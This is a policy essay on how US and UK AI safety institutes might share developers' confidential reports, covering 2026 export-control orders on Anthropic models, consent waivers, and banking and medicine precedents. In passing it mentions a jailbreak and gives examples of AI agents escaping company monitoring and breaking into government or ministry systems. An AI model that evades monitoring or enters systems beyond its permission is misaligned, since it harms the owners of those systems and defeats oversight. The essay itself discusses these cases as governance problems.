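The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which control goods, software and technology that have civilian uses but could also help a foreign military. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown published on Mondaq, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, in "tangible or intangible form". Sharing such information by telephone can therefore be an export.

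Sharing information can also count as an export when it never leaves the United States. Under the deemed export rule, a company that releases technology or source code to a foreign national in California has exported it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS does not necessarily count "merely seeing an item briefly" as a release. But a British official who spent an afternoon in Anthropic's offices reading how the company trains its models would learn the method, and if the method were controlled, the visit could be an export to Britain. A reading room would therefore help prevent leaks but would not avoid export controls.

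The export regulations exclude published material. According to Harvard Law Review, this exclusion gave Anthropic a plausible defence in June, because so many people already used one of the two models. A system card should also fall outside export control, since anyone can read it. A development report is confidential by definition, so the exclusion does not cover it. If a developer wanted every ally to know how much of its research AI does, it could avoid the export question by publishing the figure.

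A licence exception lets a company send a controlled item to certain recipients without applying for a licence. Before relying on an exception for allied governments, a developer's lawyers would have to check that it covered the technology in the report and that AISI qualified as a recipient. The recent AI rules offer little help, because BIS designed the exceptions it created in January 2025 for destinations that raised no security concern mainly for chips, and it has since removed two of them.

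### Model weights

Weights are the clearest case of technology, because anyone who has a model's weights and architecture has the whole working model. The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The rule had little practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

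The control on weights stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. A new rule formally removed it on 19 November 2026, as the same law firm reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that BIS dropped a linked provision on products made abroad.

The new rule controls remote access only to chips. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop foreign companies from getting round existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. It does not require a licence for AISI to use an American model.

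No export control category now specifically covers model weights. BIS can still tell a particular company that it needs a licence, as it told Anthropic in June 2026.

### Access to a running model

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that the two were the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public, while Mythos lacked some of the safeguards and went to a smaller group.

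Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government used an "is informed" letter, by which BIS privately tells one company that it must get a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, but never so broadly. The government did not publish this letter, but Bloomberg did four days later. Lutnick cited a statute on interim controls for emerging technology and a regulation on military-intelligence uses in countries such as China and Russia.

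He did not explain what the danger was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak. The company had only seen the technique used to find minor flaws that other public models could also find.

No published account of the letter mentions an exception for allied governments. A British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had access to both models before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic also named AISI among the bodies that had tested Fable's safeguards. AISI therefore presumably lost access because someone else had found a flaw in those safeguards.

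Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June to let listed organisations use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use it again. Anthropic described the listed organisations as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss of the models had hampered allies' cyber capabilities.

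He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases, and tell the government of any malicious activity. The US government therefore gained a new promise of information, but Lutnick mentioned no similar promise to allies.

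#### Was the order lawful?

Lawyers had good reason to doubt that Washington had this power. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the weights or source code. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS advised that using software remotely was not an export. Mondaq points out that these opinions are still on the BIS website, and that a bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS lacks that power now.

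The government's best reply is that a determined user could extract some of the technology without seeing it directly, through distillation. This means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. This argument is probably not enough, according to the Harvard Law Review, because BIS does not treat potential access as a release. The rule on deemed exports also excludes object code, the version of a program that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

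Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another argument, that some of a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology. That might work for an answer containing detailed instructions for a controlled item. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers.

The case for cutting off AISI was especially weak. The regulation Lutnick cited covers military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, and it fits Britain poorly. Commerce would have to argue that the models could reach China or Russia through AISI.

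No court has ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped its case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Commerce could try the same thing again, and a developer would have to obey or risk penalties while a court considered the question.

### A written report

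Lutnick's order applied to the models, not to information about them. Under the terms quoted, Anthropic could have told AISI in writing during those 18 days how it used Mythos 5 in its research and what had gone wrong.

But a description of research methods fits the definition of technology better than model access does, because its reader learns the method itself, which a Fable user never does. If BIS sent Anthropic a letter about such a description, the old opinions on cloud software would help the company little. BIS would still have to show which item the method helped to develop, which Lutnick did not do in June, and why sending the description to Britain was dangerous.

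Much of a development report would not count as technology in this sense. A reader could not build a model from a notice that an agent opened a ministry's files, or from a figure for how much of a company's research AI does. A test score also reveals little, but a reader could learn how to break into an email server from a log of a model doing it. Anthropic's lawyers would need to review the report section by section. The company could send AISI the incident notices and bare figures first, and ask BIS about the rest.

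Whether a developer needs a licence also depends on the destination. The November rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips and related technology going to Singapore and several other countries, but not to Britain. If OpenAI's report included technical details of the chips in its data centres, OpenAI might need a licence to send those pages to Singapore's institute but not to AISI, even though both countries belong to the Network.

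Sanctions law would probably be a weaker tool against a report. The main statute bars the president from controlling "informational materials". Harvard Law Review raises this limit as a possible problem for restricting AI models, and a written document fits the ordinary meaning of the phrase much better than a model does.

### How AISI lost early access and got it back

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only, and AISI did not get it. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a House of Commons committee in a letter that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing.

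De Zoete added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The institute had therefore lost access to one important model but kept its access to OpenAI's flagship.

Politico reported on 24 September that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the US government had reviewed them. Politico's sources were an unnamed senior administration official and an unnamed person familiar with the matter, according to CNA. An unnamed British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately respond.

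The request very likely happened, since officials of both governments confirmed it. Its wording is not public, so it is hard to know how long the companies were asked to wait.

It is less certain whether the request explains the decision on Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* said that it did, while Mint wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request. The request became public three weeks after the release, and Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had given AISI no explanation. British officials had earlier told the Financial Times that they saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. If they were right, Anthropic may have had its own reasons for the decision.

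#### The two governments' positions

The senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before American partners received the models. This makes some sense, because the government would want to fix its own systems before more people can use a model that finds flaws in common software.

The official also claimed that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, unless American agencies finished their reviews before AISI began. They may have, because the White House asked only to go first.

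The British government replied that "these risks do not stop at national borders" and that no country could deal with them alone. This is true, but it does not quite answer the American point, which was about the order of testing. The length of the delay matters more than the order. AISI would lose little if American agencies took three days, but if they took until the public release, AISI could no longer find weaknesses in the safeguards before attackers had the model, and American users would also lose the benefit of its work.

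#### The reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped the request after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In a speech in London the next day, Narayan confirmed that AISI would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III for helping ministers and technology executives reach the breakthrough.

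The on-the-record confirmation therefore comes from Britain. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Narayan was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models, but his reported remarks do not establish whether it has since tested Mythos 5.1.

### Why companies comply with a request

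No public account suggests that the September request had legal force. But Anthropic had seen in June how quickly Commerce could issue an order, and it had promised to work with the government on future releases. It had other reasons to avoid a quarrel. The Department of War had designated it a supply-chain risk in February, and the company was preparing to go public.

OpenAI also complied with a request that summer, delaying the full release of GPT-5.6 and limiting access to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers". *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, July 2026) relayed a CNBC report that both companies needed government approval for the partners in their restricted cybersecurity programmes. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two unnamed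 sources disagreed.

A request lets the White House avoid the legal doubts about the June order, because a company or customer has much less to challenge in court. A request can also be convenient for the company. If Anthropic preferred not to show AISI something, it could cite the White House's request and avoid an argument with the British government.

Britain had no legal answer to the request because the 2024 memorandum, which AISI described as covering model access, only states intentions. Narayan had to rely on persuasion, which worked within weeks. This suggests that the White House either did not care much about the policy or could achieve its aim another way.

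### Would Washington treat reports the same way?

The American official's reason would apply to some parts of a development report. If OpenAI wrote that its newest model could break into a common email server, the White House might want American agencies to update their servers before AISI read about it. The same reason would not justify withholding a figure for the share of OpenAI's research done by AI, because American agencies would have nothing to fix. If the White House asked OpenAI to withhold that figure too, it would more likely be protecting an American lead.

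Delay would be most harmful for incident notices. If American agencies had insisted on checking their own systems first in the Medicare case, Australia would have waited even longer than 84 days while its own files were at risk. A policy of reviewing information in Washington first should at least exempt notices to a government whose systems an agent has entered.

A request about reports would also be harder to enforce than one about models. AISI can't test a model until the developer sets up access, and American officials can ask who has that access. Information about a model can pass in an ordinary conversation, and de Zoete wrote that AISI talks to companies, including Anthropic, every day. A developer could tell AISI a good deal without the White House noticing, though one that needed the US government's goodwill for its next release would probably not risk it.

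A developer that wanted more certainty could ask BIS for a licence to send AISI a particular kind of report, or for written advice that it did not need one. Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted a list of named American organisations from the licence requirement, and a similar list could include AISI. Mondaq suggests that BIS could also publish the technical thresholds at which it becomes concerned about a model, so every developer would know them in advance. Either step would be more dependable than an unpublished White House request that changed within weeks.

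## Does the developer have to consent?

The developer usually has to consent, at least in the United States, where the company's written permission is the safest legal basis CAISI has for showing AISI a confidential report. It is hard to tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic has already given that permission, because their agreements with CAISI do not appear to be public. What CAISI has announced mostly concerns model access and testing. One British memorandum comes closer to covering a development report, but it has no rule on passing information to other governments.

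### What the institutes and developers have agreed

The US institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to major new models before and after their release. It also planned to give both companies feedback on safety improvements "in close collaboration with" the British institute.

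Both companies therefore knew from the start that British officials would help with the feedback, and they presumably accepted that the two institutes would discuss test results. That doesn't mean they agreed to let the US institute pass on their documents. In the joint tests later that year, the institutes could compare findings without forwarding anything the company had written.

CAISI has since renegotiated its earlier agreements and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, lists information-sharing among the agreements' purposes, along with helping the government clearly understand AI capabilities and international competition. Experts from across the US government may take part in the evaluations, some of which are held in classified settings. More American officials may therefore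 see a developer's information than in 2024, but the announcement does not mention the British institute.

CAISI may still have permission to work with AISI on American models. Their joint test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 two months later doesn't show whether it does. Within a week of the announcement, the Commerce Department had also removed details of the new agreements from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

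Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), separately makes the government's early access to models subject to "appropriate confidentiality" and nondisclosure requirements, among other protections. Depending on how officials wrote those requirements, they could stop the NSA from telling Britain anything about a model or name Britain as a permitted recipient.

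The White House told reporters on 3 August that the framework was complete but declined to disclose its contents, participants or legal basis, according to the *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (El-Mallawany, 2026). El-Mallawany is a lawyer at Protect Democracy, a non-profit that is suing four federal agencies for the text. None of the agencies had produced any records by 1 September. She says the White House reportedly acknowledged that the framework is not classified, so officials could show the terms to an ally.

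Britain has published more of its agreements. In December 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes AISI, signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025). Under it, the company will exchange technical information with AISI on frontier capabilities, including "indicators of accelerating AI progress". Those indicators could include how much of the company's research is done by AI, which is the main subject of a development report.

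The memorandum is voluntary and lasts 36 months. It has rules for personal data but none for trade secrets or onward sharing. It allows binding agreements alongside it, so Google DeepMind may well have a separate confidentiality contract with AISI. AISI says a research memorandum between the two also provides for shared access to data and ideas, but its first topics are monitoring models' written reasoning and studying AI's effects on the economy.

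DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is vaguer. It raises the possibility of "a new technical information sharing programme" with AISI and of deepening knowledge "across government" about what models can do. This wording might let the Home Office see what OpenAI tells AISI, but it doesn't address whether the Canadian government could.

A British minister told the House of Lords in March 2026 that AISI exchanges information on AI capabilities with the UK's security partners where it bears on their shared national security, according to Hansard. The minister did not say whether this includes information that developers supplied in confidence, so AISI could be sharing only its own test results, or it could have permission to share more.

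Some developers avoid the problem by dealing with several governments themselves. Microsoft announced agreements with both institutes in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. Its work with AISI covers methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and it plans to share testing priorities and methods through the Network, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. In October 2025, Anthropic signed a memorandum with Japan's institute on how companies evaluate their models, according to Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025). When a developer briefs an ally directly, no official has to ask for consent, but the ally learns only what the developer chooses to share.

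### Three ways to consent

A developer could approve each document separately, sign a standing waiver for named recipients, or accept sharing as a condition of a contract or licence. The speeds in the table are estimates because no institute has published figures on how long such requests take.

| Form of consent | Who can refuse | Likely speed | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document by document | The developer, every time | Days or weeks | Time, and the ally's privacy about what it wants to know |
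| Standing waiver for named recipients | The developer, when it signs or if it withdraws | Hours | The developer's chance to object to a particular disclosure |
| Condition of a contract or licence | The developer, but only by giving up the contract or licence | Hours, once the condition is in force | Probably some candour |

#### Document by document

Suppose Anthropic reports in its quarterly summary to CAISI that a test model twice got around the company's monitoring, and AISI asks to read that page. CAISI would forward the request to Anthropic, whose lawyers would check the page, and the company would then agree, refuse or offer a shorter version. Anthropic knows better than CAISI which details would help a competitor, so it may be able to release more of the page than a cautious official would.

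The delay may not matter for a quarterly figure, but it could matter a great deal if an agent were still inside a ministry's network. Anthropic also learns from the request what interests the British government. If AISI were investigating a suspected flaw in Anthropic's monitoring, it might prefer not to reveal that yet.

#### A standing waiver

Anthropic could instead give CAISI permission in advance to share certain kinds of information with AISI, so that CAISI could send an incident notice the same afternoon. Anthropic would keep some control by choosing the recipients and the kinds of information, and by marking pages that CAISI must not share without asking.

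Choosing the categories would take some care. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes that the two institutes share information with the Network by default unless it might be proprietary, or a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. Under this test, they would share evaluation standards and definitions of AI incidents.

Thurnherr recommends deciding case by case whether to share capability forecasts and test results on public models, but advises against giving the Network test results on unreleased models or "extensive development process knowledge". The institutes might still share these bilaterally with trusted allies. Much of a development report is development process knowledge of this kind, so a standing waiver for a whole report should name AISI rather than all ten members of the Network.

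The paper also puts detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies in the most restricted group, because they could help someone steal a model. This makes sense for a break-in at OpenAI, but much less sense when OpenAI's agent has broken into someone else's system, because the victim needs those details to repair it. Thurnherr accepts that institutes could share less detailed reports.

A standing waiver also lasts only as long as the developer is willing to keep it. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, which showed how quickly voluntary access can end. A waiver could require 60 days' notice of withdrawal and continue to cover reports already filed, so that a developer couldn't cancel it on the day it had something embarrassing to report.

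#### A condition of a contract or licence

A government could agree to buy a company's models only if the company lets CAISI share its reports with allies. The company could still refuse, but it would lose the sale.

Something similar happened in June 2026, when Anthropic promised to tell the US government about malicious activity as Commerce lifted its export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce could have asked then for permission to pass that information to AISI. Anthropic would have found that hard to refuse while its main products were offline.

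The US government could not use Executive Order 14409 to create a general licence with this condition, because the order expressly bars reading its section on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing. Britain has also kept purchasing separate from information sharing. Under the Google DeepMind memorandum, taking part neither helps nor harms the company when it competes for government business. Britain would have to change its policy to impose a purchasing condition, which would not affect a developer that did not want to sell to the government.

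### What merger waivers can teach

A large merger may need approval from both American and European competition authorities. Each authority receives confidential documents from the companies, and officials may be unable to compare what they received. Companies solve this by signing confidentiality waivers. With a template waiver, their lawyers don't have to negotiate new wording for each merger.

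Suppose two makers of hospital scanners want to merge. American officials think selling a factory in Ohio would preserve competition, while European officials want the companies to sell a factory in Germany and keep the one in Ohio to supply the buyer. If the authorities cannot discuss the companies' documents with each other, they may not notice the conflict until each has made its demand. A waiver lets them look for one solution that satisfies both.

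Companies usually agree to a waiver because they need both authorities to finish before they can complete the deal, and contradictory demands could delay it or make it unprofitable. A company that refuses a waiver may also have to answer the same questions twice and explain why its answers differ.

A company can waive only its own confidentiality. If OpenAI's report described a weakness in data centres that Microsoft runs for it, OpenAI's waiver might not cover Microsoft's information. A report on the Hugging Face attack would contain details of Hugging Face's systems, so CAISI might also need that company's permission. A waiver also allows officials to share a report but doesn't require them to, so AISI could still receive nothing if the White House objected.

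AI developers have less reason to sign a waiver than merging companies do. OpenAI does not need AISI's approval to release a model, so a waiver would not speed up any approval. The incentive is strongest just before a release, when CAISI and AISI may both be testing the model and the developer would prefer a single list of problems to fix. It is weakest for a quarterly report on automated research, which is not tied to a release date. The merger precedent therefore supports waivers for test results better than waivers for whole development reports.

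### What the medicines rules add

Merger waivers depend on the company's agreement, but American medicines law does not always require it. Under section 708 of the federal drug law and a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation, 21 CFR 20.89, the agency may give a foreign regulator some information only with the company's permission and other information without it.

Contaminated drugs illustrate the reason for such a division. A manufacturer has a good claim to control information about its manufacturing process, but a weak one to control warnings about contaminated batches. A foreign regulator needs to know which batches are affected, and patients could be harmed while officials waited for the manufacturer's lawyers. The regulator would seldom need the full manufacturing process to remove those batches from pharmacies.

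An equivalent rule for AI could let CAISI tell Australia that an OpenAI agent had opened Medicare files, whether or not OpenAI agreed. CAISI would still need permission to tell Australia how OpenAI trained the agent. Congress would have to authorize such a rule, because CAISI has no clear counterpart to these provisions.

The line would sometimes be hard to draw. If the agent escaped OpenAI's monitoring because of an unusual training method, Australian officials might ask about the method to judge whether the agent could return. CAISI could tell them which signs to look for in their logs without revealing the method. If that was not enough, someone would have to decide whether the danger justified overriding the company, and a good rule would name that person in advance.

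A medicines regulator abroad can often get data from the manufacturer, because the company wants permission to sell the drug there, but AISI has no similar power over American developers. If CAISI gave AISI a report without the developer's consent, AISI might receive something it could never have obtained itself, so the developer would lose more than a drug company usually does. That is a reason to keep any exception to consent narrow, but it hardly applies to a warning that Australia's own systems are at risk.

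### Why a developer might refuse

The most obvious worry is that a shared report will leak. Leaked research methods could help rivals, and Thurnherr points out that even test results can help them by showing which lines of research are promising. A developer can check CAISI's security before handing over a report, but it may know little about security in the ally's offices.

The ally might also use the report against the company. A clause barring the European Commission from using the report in enforcement would help, but the Commission might reasonably refuse to ignore evidence that a company had broken the law. Developers have less reason to worry about AISI because it does not regulate, though a British law on incident reports could change how they see it.

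Some allied governments have an interest in a developer's rival, as Canada does in Cohere. OpenAI could address this concern by consenting to share incident notices and test results with Canada but not research methods.

A less familiar problem is legal privilege, which lets a company keep certain communications with its lawyers out of court. After an incident, a developer's report might include its lawyers' view of who could sue and what the company did wrong. If the company shares that view with a government, people suing it may argue it has given up the protection, and courts in different countries may rule differently. Banks have special privilege rules for what they show their supervisors, but an AI developer can't assume the same rules protect it. The simplest precaution is to report what happened and leave out the legal advice.

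### Why a developer might agree

Sharing can reduce the company's work. Anthropic already deals with institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan. If each asked for its own account of automated research, with its own definitions, Anthropic's staff would have to write several versions of the same figures. Thurnherr similarly argues that common standards for evaluations would spare companies from conflicting demands. Sharing reduces work only if the allies accept one report. If AISI read Anthropic's report to CAISI and then sent 40 questions of its own, Anthropic would have gained little.

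A developer confident in its figures should also welcome a second government's opinion, because it can make the company's claims more believable. Critics doubted METR's study of Anthropic partly because of the redactions in the public version. AISI could read the full figures and say publicly whether it found them sound, without revealing them.

The developer may also learn something from allied governments. In the Medicare case, OpenAI was slow to discover what its agent had done, while the evidence may have been in Australia's logs. If Australian officials had known what to look for, they might have told OpenAI first. UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* calls for "sustained two-way collaboration" between governments and companies, which could include warnings like this.

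These benefits are strongest for incident notices and test results and weakest for research methods, where the developer risks the most and an ally has the least to offer in return. A developer acting in its own interest would therefore agree to share incident notices and test results but not research methods.

### Does consent let a developer choose its audience?

The main objection to requiring consent is that a company could report to friendly governments and avoid critical ones. For example, it could share encouraging test results with Japan and withhold an incident report from Australia. Developers can already choose which governments get access to their models.

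The usual reply is that compulsion would lead developers to put less in their voluntary reports. Thurnherr warns that companies may withhold information if an institute shares it too widely, especially information that the institute cannot demand or does not know to ask for. Development reports fit that description. CAISI cannot ask about a failed monitoring system that it does not know exists, and a developer that expects every ally to read its report has a reason not to mention the system.

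The argument is plausible, but there is no public case of a developer cutting back its reports because a government shared them. The argument also depends on the report being voluntary. If a law required Anthropic to state what share of its computing power went to autonomous research, Anthropic could not drop the figure because AISI would see it. It could still write less where the law left the wording to the company, and those parts of the report may contain the most useful explanations. Thurnherr accepts that if the institutes gain the power to compel information, good relations with companies may matter less to them.

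The reply is weakest for incidents that harm an ally. A developer might describe such an incident more fully if it knew that only CAISI would read the report, but a full account doesn't help Australia if Australia never receives it. Even a short notice giving the date, the system and the files involved would let Australian officials begin an investigation. The reply is stronger for research methods, because a forced disclosure could deprive CAISI of its best source of information and give the ally only a cautious document.

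If a developer keeps the right to refuse, governments can still tell each other when it has refused. CAISI could describe to AISI what was missing, as the UKUSA agreement required of the intelligence agencies, and pass on the developer's reason. Anthropic could then keep a training method secret without hiding that it had withheld something, and British ministers would know which company to contact.

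## How do banking supervisory colleges share secrets across borders?

Banking supervisors can give a foreign authority a bank's confidential information without the bank's permission, where their laws allow it. They do much of this through supervisory colleges, each made up of the authorities that oversee one international bank. The home supervisor is from the country where the bank is based, and host supervisors are from other countries where it operates. In normal times, banks tend to be safer when their supervisors cooperate more closely, though apparently not the largest banks. Cooperation has often failed in crises, when each authority worries about its own country's losses and may prefer to keep bad news to itself.

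This evidence is about banks, but it concerns confidential information that government bodies pass to one another, so it is more relevant to the onward sharing of development reports than to model access.

### How a college works

Banking supervisors began organised cooperation after the German bank Herstatt failed in 1974. The German authorities started bankruptcy proceedings after the German market had closed for the day, but New York was still open, and Herstatt failed to make payments there worth $600 million. Central bank governors from the Group of Ten countries then formed the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. Its 1975 guideline on banks' foreign operations encouraged home and host supervisors to exchange information, according to Bruegel, a research institute in Brussels.

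Many cross-border supervisory arrangements became formal colleges only in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, and the G20 pressed for more use of them afterwards. The Basel Committee's *Principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2014) offer guidance on how to run one, but leave much to the home supervisor.

Suppose an American bank has a large subsidiary in London and a small one in Lisbon. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), as home supervisor, is responsible for the whole group, while British and Portuguese supervisors watch the local subsidiaries. The Fed designs the college, chooses its members, plans its agenda and records what they agree to do. It is also the contact point for college matters.

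#### Who sees what

The Fed would first have to decide how large the college should be, because the Committee warns that a bigger membership can make sharing less effective. One solution is a core college of the few supervisors responsible for the main risk-taking parts of the bank, and a universal college for a wider group. The core can be as small as two authorities. The Committee also describes other structures. A bank with few important hosts may need a single group, and the supervisors of a more complicated bank may add subgroups for a region or a type of risk.

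The British supervisor would probably join the core. The Portuguese one might be left in the outer group or have no seat, even if the Lisbon subsidiary held a large share of Portugal's deposits. The Committee therefore asks home supervisors to consider the bank's importance to the host country as well as the host country's importance to the bank. If the Fed left Portugal out, it should give its reasons when asked and consider another way to share information, such as a bilateral arrangement.

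Members exchange material that a bank would not normally publish, including supervisors' own risk assessments, the results of stress tests (which estimate how the bank would cope with a severe shock), plans for capital and liquidity, and highlights of internal audits. The core college usually gets more detail, and some documents may be shared only within it. But if the core made a decision affecting the Lisbon subsidiary, the Fed should promptly tell the Portuguese supervisor, even if that supervisor was outside the core.

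Home supervisors often put documents on secure websites. At least one sends host supervisors a quarterly newsletter about the bank's finances, risks and recent audits. The core colleges of the largest banks should meet in person at least once a year. But the Committee regards a college as a continuing relationship that includes calls and emails between meetings, so an official who finds a problem should not have to wait for the next meeting to raise it.

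#### A common view of the bank's risks

The members also compare their assessments of the bank. The Fed would draw on what the British and Portuguese supervisors knew about local business, and they would use the Fed's analysis of the parent company. The three supervisors might coordinate a stress test of the whole group or inspect its risk models together. This should give them a common understanding of the bank's weaknesses, which is more useful than separate national reports that use different methods.

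Supervisory colleges generally do not make decisions, and each supervisor keeps its own legal responsibilities. In the European Union, however, home and host supervisors jointly decide how much capital and liquidity a particular bank needs. A supervisor from outside Europe can contribute to an EU college's work only after the EU supervisors in the college agree that its confidentiality rules are equivalent to theirs.

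#### The written agreements

Supervisors usually set out their rules for sharing information in memoranda of understanding, typically between two authorities. These need not be legally binding, and the Committee warns that a very prescriptive memorandum can make communication harder. A memorandum cannot override national secrecy law, so each side should tell the other about its legal restrictions beforehand. In these respects the banking memoranda resemble the 2024 US–UK memorandum on AI.

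Under the Committee's model confidentiality terms, a supervisor that receives information may use it only for lawful supervisory purposes, and its staff must keep it secret. The terms also include a form of originator control. If a Canadian supervisor asked the British for something the Fed had sent them, the British should consult the Fed and get its agreement before passing it on. The Fed could attach conditions, for example that the Canadians must be able to keep the information confidential.

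If a court orders the British supervisor to release the information, the supervisor should promptly tell the Fed what it had to release and why, and preserve confidentiality as far as the law allows. These terms are stricter than those of the Australia–Canada memorandum on AI.

Bilateral memoranda can leave gaps between members of a college. The British and Portuguese supervisors might each have an agreement with the Fed but not with each other, which would make it awkward for all three to discuss a confidential document. The Committee suggests that the supervisors amend their existing memoranda or sign a confidentiality agreement just for that college. Before signing, a supervisor should check that there is enough cross-border business to justify the agreement, that the other country's secrecy law is equivalent, and that the other authority can protect information in practice.

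Under the model terms, supervisors normally make requests in writing, but in urgent cases they can ask in any form, such as by telephone, and confirm the request in writing later.

### The American law that lets supervisors share

A memorandum is of little use to an American supervisor without a law that permits disclosure, because the Trade Secrets Act applies to banking officials as well as CAISI's. Congress passed such a law in December 1991, five months after regulators closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), a large international bank, amid a huge fraud.

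A U.S. statute, *Cooperation with foreign supervisors* (12 U.S.C. 3109), allows the Fed and three other federal banking agencies to disclose information to foreign supervisors "notwithstanding any other provision of law". That phrase overrides conflicting laws, so a Fed official who complies with the section needs no other legal permission. The government had no such clear grant of power from Congress in *Chrysler*.

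The gateway covers only information that the agency obtained while supervising or examining a bank, and it allows disclosure only to a foreign bank regulator or supervisor. The agency must also decide that the disclosure is appropriate and will not harm US interests. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, has a slightly narrower rule. The eCFR's *Disclosure of supervisory information to foreign supervisors* requires disclosure to be appropriate specifically for supervising or regulating banks.

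So the Fed could send the British supervisor its assessment of the American bank, but it could not rely on this section to send the same document to the British finance ministry unless the ministry also supervised banks. This could be a problem in a crisis, because finance ministries usually decide whether to spend public money on a rescue.

Before disclosing anything, the agency must obtain, "to the extent necessary", the foreign supervisor's agreement to keep the information confidential. This wording presumably lets the Fed rely on a standing memorandum instead of negotiating a new promise for every document. The foreign supervisor only has to promise confidentiality as far as its own law permits, so American law does not guarantee that a document will stay secret in London.

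#### Protecting what foreign supervisors send

Foreign supervisors have the same worry about documents they send to Washington, and in 2006 Congress added a protection for them. For example, the Fed can refuse a journalist's request under the US Freedom of Information Act for a confidential memo that the British supervisor sent it about a British bank. The British supervisor must have stated in writing, in good faith, that publication would break the laws that apply to the supervisor. The Fed must also have received the memo under a memorandum of understanding, a similar arrangement or its own established procedures.

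The 2006 protection does not let the Fed withhold the memo from an authorised congressional committee, or disobey a court order in a case brought by the US government. A British official who sends something to the Fed should therefore assume that a congressional committee might read it. But the official can learn the rule in advance and decide what to include in the memo.

### How banks keep their legal privilege

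Supervisors may want to read the legal advice that a bank received after a serious mistake. Most American courts that have considered the question hold that a company loses privilege "as to the world at large" when it gives privileged material to the government, according to an article from the law firm K&L Gates.

Banks have special protection under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x). A bank can give privileged information to a federal banking agency, a state bank supervisor or a foreign banking authority as part of supervision without losing the privilege against anyone else. If an American bank gave its lawyers' memo to the Fed and the British supervisor, its shareholders could not argue in a New York court that the bank had given up the privilege by doing so.

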